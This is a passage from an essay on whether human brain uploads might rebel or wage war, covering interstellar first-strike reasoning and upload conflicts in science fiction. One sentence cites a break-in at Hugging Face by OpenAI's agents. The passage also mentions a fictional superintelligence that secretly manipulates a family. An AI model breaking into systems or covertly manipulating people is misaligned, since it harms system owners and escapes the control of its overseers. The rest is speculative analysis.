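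Copying would make a revolt harder to predict. If a thousand unrelated workers each have an independent 1% chance of being willing to rebel, about ten will be willing, and their employer can probably cope. If the workers are a thousand fresh copies of one person in the same situation, there might be a 99% chance that none would rebel and a 1% chance that all would. The average number of rebels is the same, but the employer might get no early warning from a few troublemakers.

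Caplan and Hanson disagree about whether employers would use force. On Econlib, Hanson argues that threats of pain help mainly with routine physical work, and that the most productive people alive today have different motives. Caplan replies that terror works even for complex tasks if workers can't leave, citing the scientists who built Stalin's nuclear weapons. He also thinks it would work better on uploads than it did on slaves. An owner who doesn't know what each worker can do will set some quotas too high and punish people pointlessly, but the owner of many copies of one person would know very accurately what that person could achieve.

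Neither of them discusses revolt in this exchange, but the possibility of revolt weakens Caplan's case. Soviet physicists could not copy themselves or move to another country over a network. An employer who terrorised skilled programmers living inside a computer network would be taking a much greater risk.

In his notes on the book at Econlib, Caplan also suggests a much gentler picture, in which uploads are more like robots and would mainly be upset by doing a bad job for their human creators. Perhaps employers could find a few people who enjoyed the work and copy only them. But those people would still have human desires, and someone content in an ordinary job might not be content to be owned. *Reason* also doubts that copies would accept being "ended" as calmly as Hanson expects. A spur who changed her mind would have only a few hours to organise anything, but she would also have very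 little to lose.

The obvious remedy is to give uploads rights, but *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) points out that simply applying current human norms to digital minds would not always be appropriate. If every upload could vote, a clan could win an election by making enough copies of itself shortly beforehand. Biological humans might lose control of the government this way, and some would probably fight to prevent it. Uploads could still have the right to refuse work, to leave an employer and not to be deleted without their consent. Those rights would remove much of the reason to rebel without letting uploads gain political power by copying themselves.

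### What would favour peace or war

| Condition | Favours peace | Favours war |
|---|---|---|
| Computer security | Owners can protect their machines | Attackers can usually take them |
| Arrival of uploads | A few at first, on scarce hardware | Millions at once, on hardware that already exists |
| Thinking speed | A few times human speed | A thousand times human speed |
| Recovery after a war | Takes decades | Takes weeks |
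| Organisation | Many different people, bound by contracts | A few clans willing to lose most of their members |
| Human income | Everyone has investments or a share of tax revenue | Many people have only their wages |
| Location | Widely spread | A few crowded cities |
| Treatment of uploads | They can refuse work and leave | Employers own them and can delete them |

If the memo is right about cost and speed, the first uploads would be few and fairly slow, so war with humanity would be unlikely at the start. The treatment of uploads is the condition most likely to go wrong early. If running an upload costs $40,000 an hour, her employer would have a strong reason to refuse her time off and to delete her if she stopped being useful. She and the few other uploads could do little about it. But later uploads might be far more numerous, and any copied from her saved state would remember how people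 had treated her.

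## Would a civilisation of uploads attack other civilisations?

Uploads who had made peace with biological humans, or defeated them, might settle other stars. Their neighbours there could be aliens, or other descendants of humanity who had left earlier and changed along the way. Researchers have written about war with both, but they nearly always discuss advanced civilisations in general rather than uploads. The astronomer Milan Ćirković is an exception, because he argues from a society of uploads. To apply the other researchers' arguments to uploads, we have to ask what changes when the people involved are software.

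### Why distant descendants might not trust each other

The philosopher Torres argued in the journal Futures in 2018 that settling space would probably lead to war, and summarised the argument in Nautilus. Natural selection would slowly turn settlers on different planets into separate species, and technological changes to their bodies and brains would do so much faster. Their languages, religions and politics would diverge too. In time they might not understand one another's motives, or even believe the others were conscious, and people rarely feel guilty about harming something they think isn't conscious.

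Distrust could then be enough to start a war. If one species builds defences, its neighbour may mistake them for preparations to attack and arm itself, leaving both in more danger although neither wanted to fight. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. Within a country, police and courts keep most people out of this dilemma, and Thomas Hobbes called the power behind them a Leviathan. Torres thinks no Leviathan could govern space, because even a signal to the fairly close star Gliese 581 takes about 20 years. Torres also doubts threats of retaliation would keep the peace, since a victim with billions of possible enemies might not know which one had attacked.

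Torres writes about evolved and technologically altered species, and assumes that there are no aliens, but much of the argument also applies to uploads. Uploads could edit their own minds, so they might diverge even faster. But two upload populations descended from the same people would have little reason to doubt each other's consciousness. A biological civilisation might doubt that uploads are conscious, and might think that destroying a planet of them was no worse than switching off some machines. Uploads could therefore be in more danger from biological neighbours than those neighbours would be from them.

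*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a blog post that sets out Torres's argument as premises and a conclusion, points out that if peace requires a Leviathan and space can't have one, it follows only that settling space leaves a catastrophic war possible, not that one is likely. The post argues that isolation would make war less likely, because Hobbes's trap requires a scarce resource and a rival close enough to take it, and colonists would have little reason to care what their neighbours 200 light years away were doing.

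Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, adds that people will modify themselves whether or not they leave Earth. Staying home to avoid having strange neighbours around distant stars may therefore lead to equally strange neighbours on the same planet. Gottlieb expects distance to protect settlements from many of each other's disasters, but not from unaligned AGI, which would probably reach every colony if it reached Earth. Hostile uploads might be a similar exception, since they could travel by radio.

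### Ćirković's uploads

Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, replies that Torres attributes the motives of biological minds to posthuman ones. Aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin are products of natural selection, and he expects a postbiological society to lose them. His example is the upload society in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. Its members copy themselves easily, send copies on intergalactic journeys and later merge with any that are willing. They have no genes to pass on, face no threats from their environment and don't compete for living space.

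This describes uploads who have already changed a great deal. A faithful emulation copies the brain's drives along with everything else, and Hanson expects most human desires to survive uploading. Ćirković also weakens his own case later in the paper. He imagines an AI that maximises the number of spaceships competing with one that maximises the number of paperclips, and concludes that the spaceship builder would win and fill the universe with its values. That competition is natural selection among postbiological minds, and it favours the ones that expand.

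Ćirković's points about logistics are more convincing. An invader would arrive after years or centuries of travel, far from any supplies, to face defenders who knew their own system and could concentrate their forces. Defenders who were losing could wreck whatever the invader had come for. Plunder would also be unnecessary, because even if settlers had claimed 99% of the galaxy's stars, billions would remain undefended. Torres mentions weapons that could destroy a galaxy, but Ćirković calculates that tearing the Milky Way's stars apart from one another would take tens of millions of years and more energy than 3,000 suns would release if all their mass were converted. He allows that an attacker with far better technology might win easily, which is possible when humanity's descendants meet aliens but unlikely when they meet each other.

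A civilisation might still fight to spread a religion or ideology. Ćirković thinks transmitting its ideas would take fewer resources than conquest, just as modern religions rely more on televangelists than on crusaders, and he suggests that harmful ideas could travel as self-reproducing software. Such software would be more dangerous to uploads than to biological beings. Taking over a biological civilisation's computers would cause chaos, but taking over an upload civilisation's computers could allow the software to erase or enslave the population. The software would travel at the speed of light and take very few resources to send.

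The defence is to avoid running programs from strangers. Aliens would struggle to write software for machines they had never seen, unless the victims helped. Upload populations that shared an origin would be more exposed, because they might still use compatible machines and would want to exchange travellers. Every traveller who arrived by radio would be a large foreign program that the hosts would have to run before they could talk to the traveller.

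### Selection for fast expansion

Even if most uploads were peaceful and stayed at home, other civilisations would meet the ones who left. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asks what kind of colonists would be at the edge of a long wave of settlement. His model applies to any colonists who have varied values and can act on them. They land at an "oasis", such as a star, grow a colony, and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever arrives first.

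Let x be the distance a seed travels and T the time from founding one colony to founding the next, including both growth and flight. Let G be the average number of new colonies that each colony manages to found. The speed of the frontier is then

the largest possible x/T for which G ≥ 1.

If each frontier colony founded more than one successor, some could pull ahead by leaving earlier or flying further, even if they founded fewer successors. Their descendants would become the new frontier. Eventually only colonists who gave up everything else for speed would remain there, and on average only one of the seeds launched from each frontier colony would survive to found another.

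Uploads should be good at colonising other star systems, because they need no farms or breathable air and can produce a new generation by copying themselves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that seeds fly ten light years at half the speed of light, which takes 20 years. Biological settlers who then need 80 years to build a colony and launch the next seeds advance ten light years every 100 years, or at a tenth of the speed of light. Uploads who need only five years advance the same distance every 25 years, or at two fifths of the speed of light. If both set out from the same region, uploads would soon make up the whole frontier.

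However, Hanson's model describes a race for empty stars, with no battles and no differences in how hard each oasis is to defend. Hanson (2008), a later essay on the same theme, assumes that colonists from Earth meet no aliens. Such colonists would have a reason to avoid war, since anyone who stopped to fight would fall behind. But they would also have little reason to spare an inhabited system that had something they needed, because selection would have removed colonists who paused to consider the inhabitants.

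The selection also takes many generations. *Space races* observes that settlement distances in Hanson's model are small. Its authors had earlier outlined how a civilisation could send probes to every reachable galaxy using a small fraction of one solar system's resources. Uploads who launched such probes from home would go through far fewer generations, so their values would have fewer chances to change. A founding population that disliked war might be able to keep its colonies peaceful if it planned the whole expansion at the start.

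### What expansion would look like from outside

An expanding civilisation can destroy another without any hostility. *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2018) addresses the puzzle of why we see no aliens, given how many places they could have come from. It compares the first species to reach the stars with a construction crew that demolishes an anthill. The crew has nothing against ants and may not notice them. Even if the species tried to be careful, its self-replicating probes might still destroy other civilisations.

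In 2021, Hanson and three co-authors used the word "grabby" for civilisations that expand quickly, last a long time, visibly change the regions they occupy, and prevent new civilisations from arising there, whether deliberately or as a side effect. They inferred that such civilisations are probably on their way because humanity seems to have appeared early. If intelligent life must pass through n very improbable steps, the chance that it has arisen on a planet by time t grows roughly as tⁿ. With six such steps, only 1 in 64 of the civilisations on long-lived planets would arise in the first half of the time available, since 0.5⁶ = 1/64. Some stars may keep planets habitable for trillions of years, so arriving after less than 14 billion looks surprisingly early. It would be less surprising if grabby civilisations were about to fill the universe and prevent later ones from arising.

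They estimate that each grabby civilisation would take over between 100,000 and 10 million galaxies before others surrounded it, and that our descendants would meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. One objection is that if grabby civilisations will fill the universe, most of the minds that ever exist will belong to one, so it is surprising that ours do not. The scenario also requires all of its assumptions to be true, and nobody has yet shown that travel between galaxies is possible.

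The model doesn't depend on what the expanding minds are made of, but uploads would fit it well. Civilisations in their path might have little warning. A frontier that set out from 100 million light years away at 99% of the speed of light would arrive about a million years after the first light from its departure, and the sky would look empty for the 100 million years before that light arrived. Those civilisations could not tell from a distance whether the newcomers meant to conquer, trade with or ignore them.

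If two grabby civilisations met, both would probably have reached the limits of technology long before, so neither would have the overwhelming superiority that Ćirković thinks an attacker needs, and they might settle for a border. Most victims of grabby civilisations would be young civilisations like ours.

### The dark forest

Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest* gave its name to an argument for attacking any civilisation you discover. Every civilisation wants to survive, and none can be sure of another's intentions. A weak neighbour may become dangerous before your next message reaches it. On this argument, waiting could be fatal, so it is safer to destroy the neighbour at once and otherwise to stay hidden. Some people think this is why we have detected no other civilisations, but we would also detect none if none existed.

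Fast travel makes the threat worse. A one-kilogram probe at a tenth of the speed of light has as much energy as about 100,000 tonnes of TNT, so even a ship full of peaceful uploads could be used as a weapon. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers ships travelling so close to the speed of light that their signals would arrive only 0.15 seconds before them. It concludes that civilisations living at such speeds would have a strong motive to hide or to destroy possible enemies in advance, because time on board passes so slowly that threats would appear almost without warning. Uploads who lived on a planet and ran at a thousand times human speed would have more subjective time to react, but 0.15 seconds would still feel like only two and a half minutes.

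Whether striking first makes sense depends on the odds. Let p be the chance that a neighbour will attack if you wait, and L what you would lose in the attack. Waiting then costs pL on average. A first strike costs c, and there is a chance r that it fails and the neighbour retaliates, which also costs you L. Striking pays only if pL > c + rL, or

p > r + c/L

Suppose that L is 100, c is 5 and r is 10%. Striking is then worthwhile only if you think an attack is more than 15% likely. If you are uploads with backups around several other stars, L might be only 20. Then c/L rises from 5% to 25%, and the threshold rises to 35%. If your neighbours are uploads too, their backups make them harder to destroy, so r might rise to 40%, which would raise the threshold to 65%.

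This appears to contradict the earlier finding that backups and loyal copy clans make uploads more willing to fight. The two findings differ in whether backups protect uploads from any attack or only from retaliation. The formula assumes that retaliation does as much damage as being attacked first. If the loss from retaliation is instead R, striking first is worthwhile when p > (rR + c)/L. Suppose that uploads normally live in one place, where a surprise attack would cause the full loss of 100, but scatter copies of themselves before striking, so that retaliation would cause a loss of only 10. Even with r at 40%, the threshold falls to (4 + 5)/100, or 9%. Permanent backups therefore make a first strike less attractive, but being able to scatter just before a war makes it more attractive, so neighbours who saw a sudden evacuation would have good reason to worry.

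The calculation includes only two civilisations, but no civilisation could be sure that there were no others. In the preprint *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) examined sixteen treatments of this decision and found that ten assume a known set of players. He considers what happens when unseen third parties might attack the civilisation making the decision, help it, or strike its neighbour themselves.

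One of Dam's examples should favour striking, because the neighbour is certain to attack in every round after the first. A civilisation that nobody attacks has a 90% chance of surviving each round, an enemy attack is 99% lethal, and the civilisation's own strikes succeed 90% of the time. Over three rounds, it can expect to be present for 2.63 if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. But an unseen third party might punish the striker, or might have stopped the aggressor anyway. Dam shows that striking is certain to remain better, whatever else the civilisation believes about third parties, only if it thinks the chance of them acting is at most 44.5%. With 200 later rounds instead of two, the limit falls to 3.9%.

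That matters for uploads, who might hope to live indefinitely and so would plan for many rounds. Above the limit, their best choice depends on what they think the strangers would do, so the result doesn't show that they would be wrong to strike. It also counts against confident arguments for peace, because without further assumptions the limit for collaborating is also below one half. That limit can approach one if the civilisation knows its neighbour completely and assumes that no stranger would help it.

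Uploads would find it difficult to hide. As Dam points out, whatever a civilisation uses to store knowledge and think with takes up space and can't reach absolute zero, so others could in principle detect it. A large population of uploads would need many computers, which would give off heat.

### Minds that turn inward or wait

Advanced minds might have no interest in their neighbours. John Smart's transcension hypothesis, published in 2012, is that they move into ever smaller, denser and more efficient computers and end up in something like a black hole, where nobody outside can see them. Uploads would have a practical reason to start moving into smaller, denser computers. The faster they think, the more any signal delay would bother them, and a colony around another star would be almost useless to anyone who wanted to talk to it.

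The argument that uploads would turn inward requires nearly all of them to make that choice. If 999 of every 1,000 upload societies turned inward, the remaining one could still settle the galaxy, and other civilisations would meet that one. Hanson's selection effect also operates within a single society if dissenters are free to leave.

In 2017, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković proposed a different reason for restraint, the aestivation hypothesis. (To aestivate is to sleep through a hot season.) Erasing one bit of information uses at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, so computing should take less energy as the universe cools. A civilisation that waited until the far future might get 10³⁰ times as much computing from the same resources. Uploads could wait more easily than anyone else, because they could switch themselves off and feel no time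 pass.

Hanson and the physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel later disputed the physics behind the calculation. It assumes a computer must dump its waste entropy into the cosmic background, but the present universe has plenty of other places to put it, so they saw no such gain from waiting.

Even if the physics is right, sleepers might not be peaceful. Expanding neighbours could use up the matter and energy they were saving, so sleepers would have a motive to leave armed guards and perhaps to destroy those neighbours early. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Carl Sagan and William Newman expected long-lived civilisations to be peaceful, because aggressive ones would destroy themselves with their own weapons. But *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* reports that they also argued that intelligent beings would limit their own growth and try to destroy any life that did not.

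### Thousands of years between messages

Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is about 4.2 light years away, so a message and its reply take about 8.4 years. An upload running at a thousand times human speed would experience that wait as 8,400 years, which is longer than recorded history. At five times human speed, the wait would feel like 42 years.

Ćirković uses communication delays to argue that Torres exaggerates. Delays within the solar system last minutes or hours, which he calls trivial. Between nearby stars they last years or decades, which he thinks is comparable to the delays in ancient empires. He accepts that some of Torres's fears apply when delays reach thousands of years. But for fast uploads, delays between even the nearest stars would feel that long. A message to Mars and back takes 25 minutes on average, which would feel like 17 days to them.

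The delay would make a war very hard to plan. If uploads at Proxima Centauri sent a force to attack the Sun's uploads at a tenth of the speed of light, their latest information would be 4.2 years old at launch, and the voyage would take another 42 years. By the time the force arrived, defenders running at a thousand times human speed would have had about 46,000 subjective years to develop beyond what the attackers knew at launch. The soldiers could spend the voyage switched off, but their weapons would still be out of date. A believer in the dark forest would argue for attacking before a neighbour becomes so advanced, but at interstellar distances it may already be too late when you first see it.

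Running faster would also make friendly civilisations diverge more between messages. As an illustration, two colonies might be founded by copies of the same thousand people, and each might lose 1% of its remaining original customs and values every subjective century (an invented rate). If a message and its reply took 8.4 years, colonies running at a thousand times human speed would live through 84 centuries during the exchange, and each would keep 0.99⁸⁴, or 43%, of its original culture. If they changed independently, they would still share only about 18% of that culture. At five times human speed, they would share more than 99%. They would take almost 1,700 calendar years to diverge as much as the faster colonies, which would give them time to notice the change and discuss it.

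Drift would make treaties between the colonies less dependable, though it would not necessarily make the colonies hostile. By the time one side had accepted a treaty, the other might have a different government and different ideas about keeping promises. Colonies that wanted to stay on good terms could agree to run more slowly, or appoint ambassadors who spent most of their time switched off, so that the same people handled each message and its reply.

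Uploads might be able to create something like the Leviathan that Torres thinks is impossible in space. Before the colonists left, they could choose a group of judges whom everyone trusted and send copies of them to every settlement. The copies could settle disputes without waiting for a ruling from a distant capital, and restarting them from their saved states would protect them from drift. But each colony would control the computers its judges ran on. If one colony tampered with its judges, the others might not find out for years, and a fast colony could do a great deal in that time.

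## Hostile and peaceful uploads in fiction

Janet Asimov's novel *Mind Transfer* came out in 1988, the same year as Moravec's *Mind Children*. Asimov's novel opens with human extremists storming the laboratories of a family that pioneered the transfer of human minds into robot bodies, which the extremists have just got banned on Earth. Later writers have put uploads on every side of a war. Most of their plots rely on causes of conflict that theorists also discuss, but some of the details serve only the story.

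### A war over what counts as survival

Hannu Rajaniemi's trilogy, which begins with *The Quantum Thief* (2010), is set in something like the world Hanson imagined in 1994. Nobody has managed to build a superintelligent AI from scratch, and the most powerful people in the Solar System are uploads who have copied themselves on an enormous scale. An alliance of these uploads, the Sobornost, rules the inner system, and each Founder commands a clan of their own copies. The alliance follows the Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov, who wanted humanity to resurrect everyone who had ever died.

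Its enemies, the zoku, are minds linked by quantum entanglement. They take their principles from the no-cloning theorem, the result in physics that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. They believe that a copy of a person is somebody else, and that the Founders' plan to resurrect everyone would therefore kill everyone. The war between them has already destroyed Jupiter.

The conflict depends on whether an upload is the same person as the original. Two sides that want the same land can divide it, but it is hard to see what compromise the Founders could offer people who regard uploading as murder.

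Theorists have written little about this kind of war, though Shulman's work on copy clans suggests how it might start. He thinks some uploads would hardly mind deletion as long as another copy survived. People who believed that a surviving copy was enough would copy themselves more readily than others, so the belief could come to dominate a population of uploads whether or not it was true. Believers might then see little wrong with scanning others by force. In the trilogy, copies of one Founder kidnap minds on Mars.

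In Rajaniemi's fiction, copies of the same mind don't always stay loyal to each other. His hero, the thief Jean le Flambeur, discovers that the secret ruler of a Martian city is another copy of himself, and the two become enemies. The Founders also plot against one another, and one of them has Jean freed from prison to use him against the rest. Hanson doubts that loyalty would hold across very large groups, so he would find this more believable than an alliance that never split.

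### Passengers in a chain letter

In David Brin's *Existence* (2012), an astronaut who clears debris from Earth's orbit catches a crystal containing uploaded aliens of several species. They invite humanity to join them. They explain that civilisations don't last, but a few people from each can survive as passengers in probes like this one. In return, humanity must build and launch a vast number of new probes carrying copies of the existing passengers.

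The passengers can do harm without hating anyone, because a civilisation that accepts the offer may spend its wealth on probes instead of on saving itself.

A simple calculation shows why such probes might spread. Let N be the number of probes that a persuaded civilisation launches, and p the chance that any one of them reaches another civilisation and persuades it. The average number of new converts is

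R = N × p

The probes can keep spreading if each civilisation launches enough of them for at least one, on average, to succeed. If only one probe in a million succeeds, each civilisation has to launch at least a million. Over many rounds, the most common passengers will be those best at persuading their hosts to build more probes, whether or not they tell the truth. In Brin's novel, a second crystal turns up with a passenger who calls the others liars.

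Theorists defend this cause of conflict. Hanson's model of colonisation includes almost the same condition, and Ćirković suggested that harmful ideas could travel between stars as self-reproducing software. But Hanson's colonists can use an empty star system, while Brin's passengers depend on a chain letter, which needs someone to read it and a factory to copy it. The passengers therefore have a reason to keep their hosts alive at least until the new probes leave.

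In his 1983 paper *The Great Silence*, Brin had also considered the possibility of much more violent probes that replicate themselves and destroy any civilisation they find. Researchers now call this the berserker hypothesis, after a series of novels by Fred Saberhagen.

### Priced out of the Solar System

In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005), the first uploads are spiny lobsters that want to escape from humans. By the end of the century, posthuman minds descended from uploads, which others call the Vile Offspring, are dismantling the inner planets to make computers. The growing shells of machinery around the Sun block so much light that plants on Earth are dying. Many people have fled to balloon cities in Saturn's atmosphere and expect the Offspring to dismantle Earth next.

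The Offspring don't set out to exterminate anyone. They trade through Economics 2.0, a system far more efficient than a human market, but a person can't take part without what Stross calls "dehumanizing cognitive surgery". Anyone who refuses becomes poor by comparison and can't stop the others from using up the planets. In *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models*, Marszalski observes that economists of every school have assumed that an economy exists to meet the needs of biological human beings, which is no longer true in the novel.

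The two sides in the novel are divided by how far people have edited themselves, not by whether they are uploads. One of the main characters, Amber Macx, has spent 28 years travelling as an upload aboard a starship the size of a can of baked beans. When she returns, a son she has never met, born to the biological Amber who stayed behind, demands nearly twenty years of child support from her. Lawmakers had made copies liable for one another's debts to stop people from escaping bankruptcy by dying temporarily. Although she and her crew are software, they have kept recognisably human minds, so they end up at Saturn with the other refugees.

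Tallinn and Salamon had similar fears about competition. Stross adds a physical process that would harm the losers even if the winners felt no malice. On his blog, he compared the humans in the book to the dodo.

The speed of the destruction looks like a dramatic convenience. Stross allows only a few decades for building machines that could capture and use the energy needed, which would be harder than finding enough energy. According to the novel, lifting Jupiter's mass into orbit would take centuries even with all the Sun's power, but pulling Earth apart against its own gravity would take roughly 2 × 10³² joules, which the Sun gives off in about a week.

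*Accelerando* also illustrates the danger of running a stranger's software. Amber's ship brings home an alien that is a fraudulent financial scheme disguised as a giant slug. Her mother gets rid of some debt collectors by letting them take the slug, which then gets loose in Economics 2.0. Amber allows it 64 doublings to spread, which would turn one copy into about 18 billion billion. The characters expect a market crash within hours.

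### Governments with uploads of their own

The animated series *Pantheon* (2022–2023) adapts a group of stories by Ken Liu. In one of them, *The Gods Will Not Be Slain*, uploads push countries towards war while a girl's uploaded father tries to stop them. The series gives governments a larger role than the stories do.

According to the fan-written Pantheon Wiki, most of the first uploads in Pantheon are people whose minds a company has copied without their knowledge so that they will keep working for it. One of them, Vinod Chanda, finds out that he is an upload. Hoping not to be alone, he sends instructions for uploading to six of the governments most capable of cyberwarfare, which make their own uploads and use them as weapons. When the public learns of this, governments shut down the public internet and release Safesurf, a program that hunts and erases uploads. Stephen Holstrom, who founded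 the company and is now an upload himself, writes a deadly virus in revenge. A young man, Caspian Keyes, uploads himself to stop it and dies.

The war depends on computers in the series being easy to break into and on several rivals getting the technology at once. Eckersley and Sandberg also consider both conditions important, and they warn against making the technology open while computers are this insecure, as Chanda does.

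Other parts of the plot are less plausible. A government that wants to attack computer networks doesn't need an uploaded person, as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows. An early upload would also lack the speed that makes the characters formidable. One of them lives through five years in three weeks, which is about 87 times human speed. At the sceptical memo's limit of five times human speed, she would live through only 15 weeks in that time.

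The uploads in Pantheon have a weakness that has some basis in theory. Those who run too fast lose their memories and eventually decay into a vegetative state, which Pantheon Wiki attributes to minds having to hold more memories than they are used to. A real emulation with slightly wrong update rules might also seem healthy at first and get worse as its experience accumulated. The cure in the series, combining an upload's code with someone else's, has much less to support it. Two uploads made by enemy countries, Israel and Iran, merge into one being this way.

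Twenty years after the crisis, more than half of humanity has uploaded, and most of the uploads are in storage because the computers don't have enough room. Local people oppose a plan to build more computers because one of the sites is on Inca ruins. This is a quieter conflict between uploads and biological people, and probably a more likely one.

### Quarrels among copies

Dennis E. Taylor's Bobiverse novels, which begin with *We Are Legion (We Are Bob)* (2016), follow Bob Johansson, an engineer who dies in an accident and wakes more than a century later as software belonging to an American theocracy. The theocracy puts him in charge of a self-replicating space probe. He copies himself at each new star, and the copies explore, help the survivors of a war on Earth to emigrate, and look after less advanced species.

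Bob has three kinds of enemy. The first is another upload, a Brazilian officer called Medeiros, whose country sent him out in a probe like Bob's. He attacks Bob's copies light years from home. A faithful emulation of a loyal soldier would still be loyal to his country, so Medeiros needs no posthuman motive. People who want to choose whom to upload should take this seriously, because armed forces would be choosing too.

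The Others are an alien species that strips star systems of metal and kills everything living there. The Bobs fail to save most of the inhabitants of one planet, and eventually destroy the Others' home system. The Bobs have backups, so they lose less in a war than a biological species would, but the people they are protecting have none. In the calculation from the previous section, the Bobs have to count their neighbours' potential losses as well as their own, which makes a first strike easier to justify.

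Taylor's Bobs have seen what the Others do, so they also avoid the hardest part of that decision, which is guessing whether an attack is coming. Real civilisations might have only a faint signal to go on, and most of the theoretical argument is about what to do in that position.

The third enemy is a group of Bob's own copies. By the fourth novel, *Heaven's River* (2020), the copies have copied themselves for so many generations that some barely resemble him. One faction believes that uploads should stop interfering with less advanced species, and it attacks the others when they won't agree. Taylor attributes the split to "replicative drift", which is the value drift that Eth and Salamon worried about. It also fits Hanson's view that shared origins wouldn't guarantee cooperation.

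Taylor has the copies diverge too early, though. Each new Bob wakes with a different temperament, which helps readers tell them apart. Two uploads started from the same saved state should have the same temperament at first.

### The rescuers and the worker

In Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997), uploads have the opportunity to conquer biological humanity but no reason to do it. They live in "polises", computers that hold whole societies and take up very little space. When two neutron stars are about to collide close enough to devastate life on Earth, two citizens borrow robot bodies, slow their thinking to human speed and go to warn the remaining biological humans. They offer to upload anyone who wants it.

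Many of the biological humans the uploads have come to help suspect a trick. Their distrust leads to deaths, because there is little time to prepare and the collision does as much damage as the uploads had feared. Egan's biological humans have altered themselves so much that some groups can no longer talk to others. He invents a community of "bridgers", who arrange their own alterations so that each person can understand the next and messages can pass along the chain. The bridgers are an answer to Torres's fear that diverging peoples would stop understanding each other.

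Peace depends on the uploads needing almost nothing that biological people have, which is easier to believe of a polis with a stable population than of Hanson's crowded economy of copies. A polis created Egan's main character, Yatima, as software without copying anyone's brain, so Yatima's gentleness is weak evidence of how an emulated person would behave. Egan also included people who used to be biological, and they keep their griefs and attachments.

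The upload in *Lena* (2021), a short story by qntm, never fights back, though it has good reason to. The story is written as an encyclopedia article about the first working scan of a human brain, which researchers made from a graduate student called Miguel Acevedo in 2031. People all over the world copy the scan and put it to work. Acevedo comes to regret being scanned and wants all the copies deleted, but he can't get them back. The title refers to a photograph of a woman that computer scientists used for decades as a standard test image.

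Acevedo's scan remains popular because he was excited to take part when researchers made it. Each new copy wakes up in that mood and is willing to work. Most people scanned later knew what happens to uploads, so their copies wake up terrified. Users get better results if they give Acevedo a false date, so that he thinks he is still in the hopeful early days of uploading.

*Lena* suggests one reason mistreated uploads might not revolt. Once Acevedo's copies understand their position, they are no more contented than Chanda in *Pantheon*. But Chanda can reach a network and contact people outside, while each of Acevedo's copies starts with no memory of what happened to the others. An employer that could keep uploads isolated and restart them often could treat them terribly without much risk. Shulman proposes the same methods, resetting and deleting copies, as a way to make uploads trustworthy.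 *Lena* shows that they would work as well for someone who wanted cheap labour, and that the lack of a revolt would not be evidence that uploads were treated decently.

### A war over virtual hells

Non-uploaded people might go to war over how others treat uploads. In Iain M. Banks's *Surface Detail* (2010), many civilisations can record the minds of the dying, and some of them send the recordings to virtual hells. Defenders of the hells say that fear of punishment keeps the living in order. Other civilisations want to abolish the hells.

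To avoid a real war, the two sides agree to fight a simulated one and accept the result. After decades of fighting, the side that wants to close the hells is losing. Some of its leaders decide to cheat, first by hacking and then by attacking the computers that run the hells.

The agreement fails because the losers can't accept the outcome. A country that lost a simulated war over fishing rights might keep its promise rather than fight a real war, but people who think the other side is torturing billions of minds are much less likely to do so, and it isn't obvious that they should.

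Theorists who discuss the mistreatment of uploads mostly ask whether it would be wrong and whether uploads would rebel. Banks adds outsiders who care enough about uploads to fight for them, as some abolitionists did over slavery. Such concern is a plausible cause of war, because people already disagree about whether software could be conscious. Those who think it can may see a data centre running uploads as a cruel experiment. Biological humans could then kill each other over uploads who had no means of fighting.

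### What a story is evidence for

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist whose joke Salamon quoted, wrote the 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* because he was tired of people bringing up *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* in discussions of AI. A novelist chooses every event in a story, so the events are not a sample of what happens in the world and should not be counted as observations.

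The point is clearer in terms of probability. To learn whether uploads are dangerous from the fact that someone wrote a novel about an upload war, you would multiply your existing odds by

P(war novel, if uploads are dangerous) / P(war novel, if uploads are safe)

Wars make good plots whether or not real uploads would turn hostile. If 80% of novels about uploads would include a war in either case, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.8 = 1, and reading another such novel shouldn't change your estimate of how likely hostility is. Peaceful stories such as *Diaspora* are no better as evidence.

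Yudkowsky also warned that details make a story more convincing while making it less likely. For the events of *Pantheon* to happen, a company must upload people before anyone builds AGI and keep it secret. One of the uploaded people must find out and contact the outside world. Several governments must then use his instructions to make their own uploads, and those uploads must get through each other's defences. If each of these six steps had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, which is an invented and probably generous figure, the chance of the whole sequence would be 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. The chance of some war involving uploads could be higher, because one could start in many other ways, but someone who has watched the series will find its version easiest to imagine.

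People can be influenced by a story even when they know it is invented. In a 2023 remark quoted on Willison's blog, Stross complained that rich technologists had mistaken old dystopian novels for a road map, and insisted that science-fiction authors are entertainers. Some readers still use his novel *Accelerando* to think about the future. *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, a forum post, recommends it to people who expect AI to advance gradually while something like a normal economy continues. The poster thinks such a future is unlikely, but wanted a detailed account of it and found the novel's broad outline still fairly reasonable. Stross thinks horrible things are happening in the background of the book, including the deaths of most of humanity. He and the poster disagree about whether the outcome is nice, and the novel can't settle how likely it is.

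Fiction is more useful for working out how something could happen. Brin's chain letter shows that uploads could do enormous damage without an army, though it isn't evidence of whether such probes exist. Anyone can check this reasoning without believing the plot, and it would be just as good in an essay.

Rajaniemi and Taylor make uploads the most important minds in their stories by leaving out superintelligent AI. When writers include it, uploads of ordinary people matter much less. Banks's most powerful characters are artificial minds that run starships, and in *Accelerando* the family's robot cat turns out to be a superintelligence that has been manipulating them for years. In the Orion's Arm Universe Project, a shared setting, human emulation arrives almost three centuries from now, long after AI. One of its contributors suggests that AIs might by then consider the technology superfluous.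 Most forecasts also put AGI well before the first human upload, contrary to the unstated assumption behind stories in which uploads fight among themselves over the Solar System.
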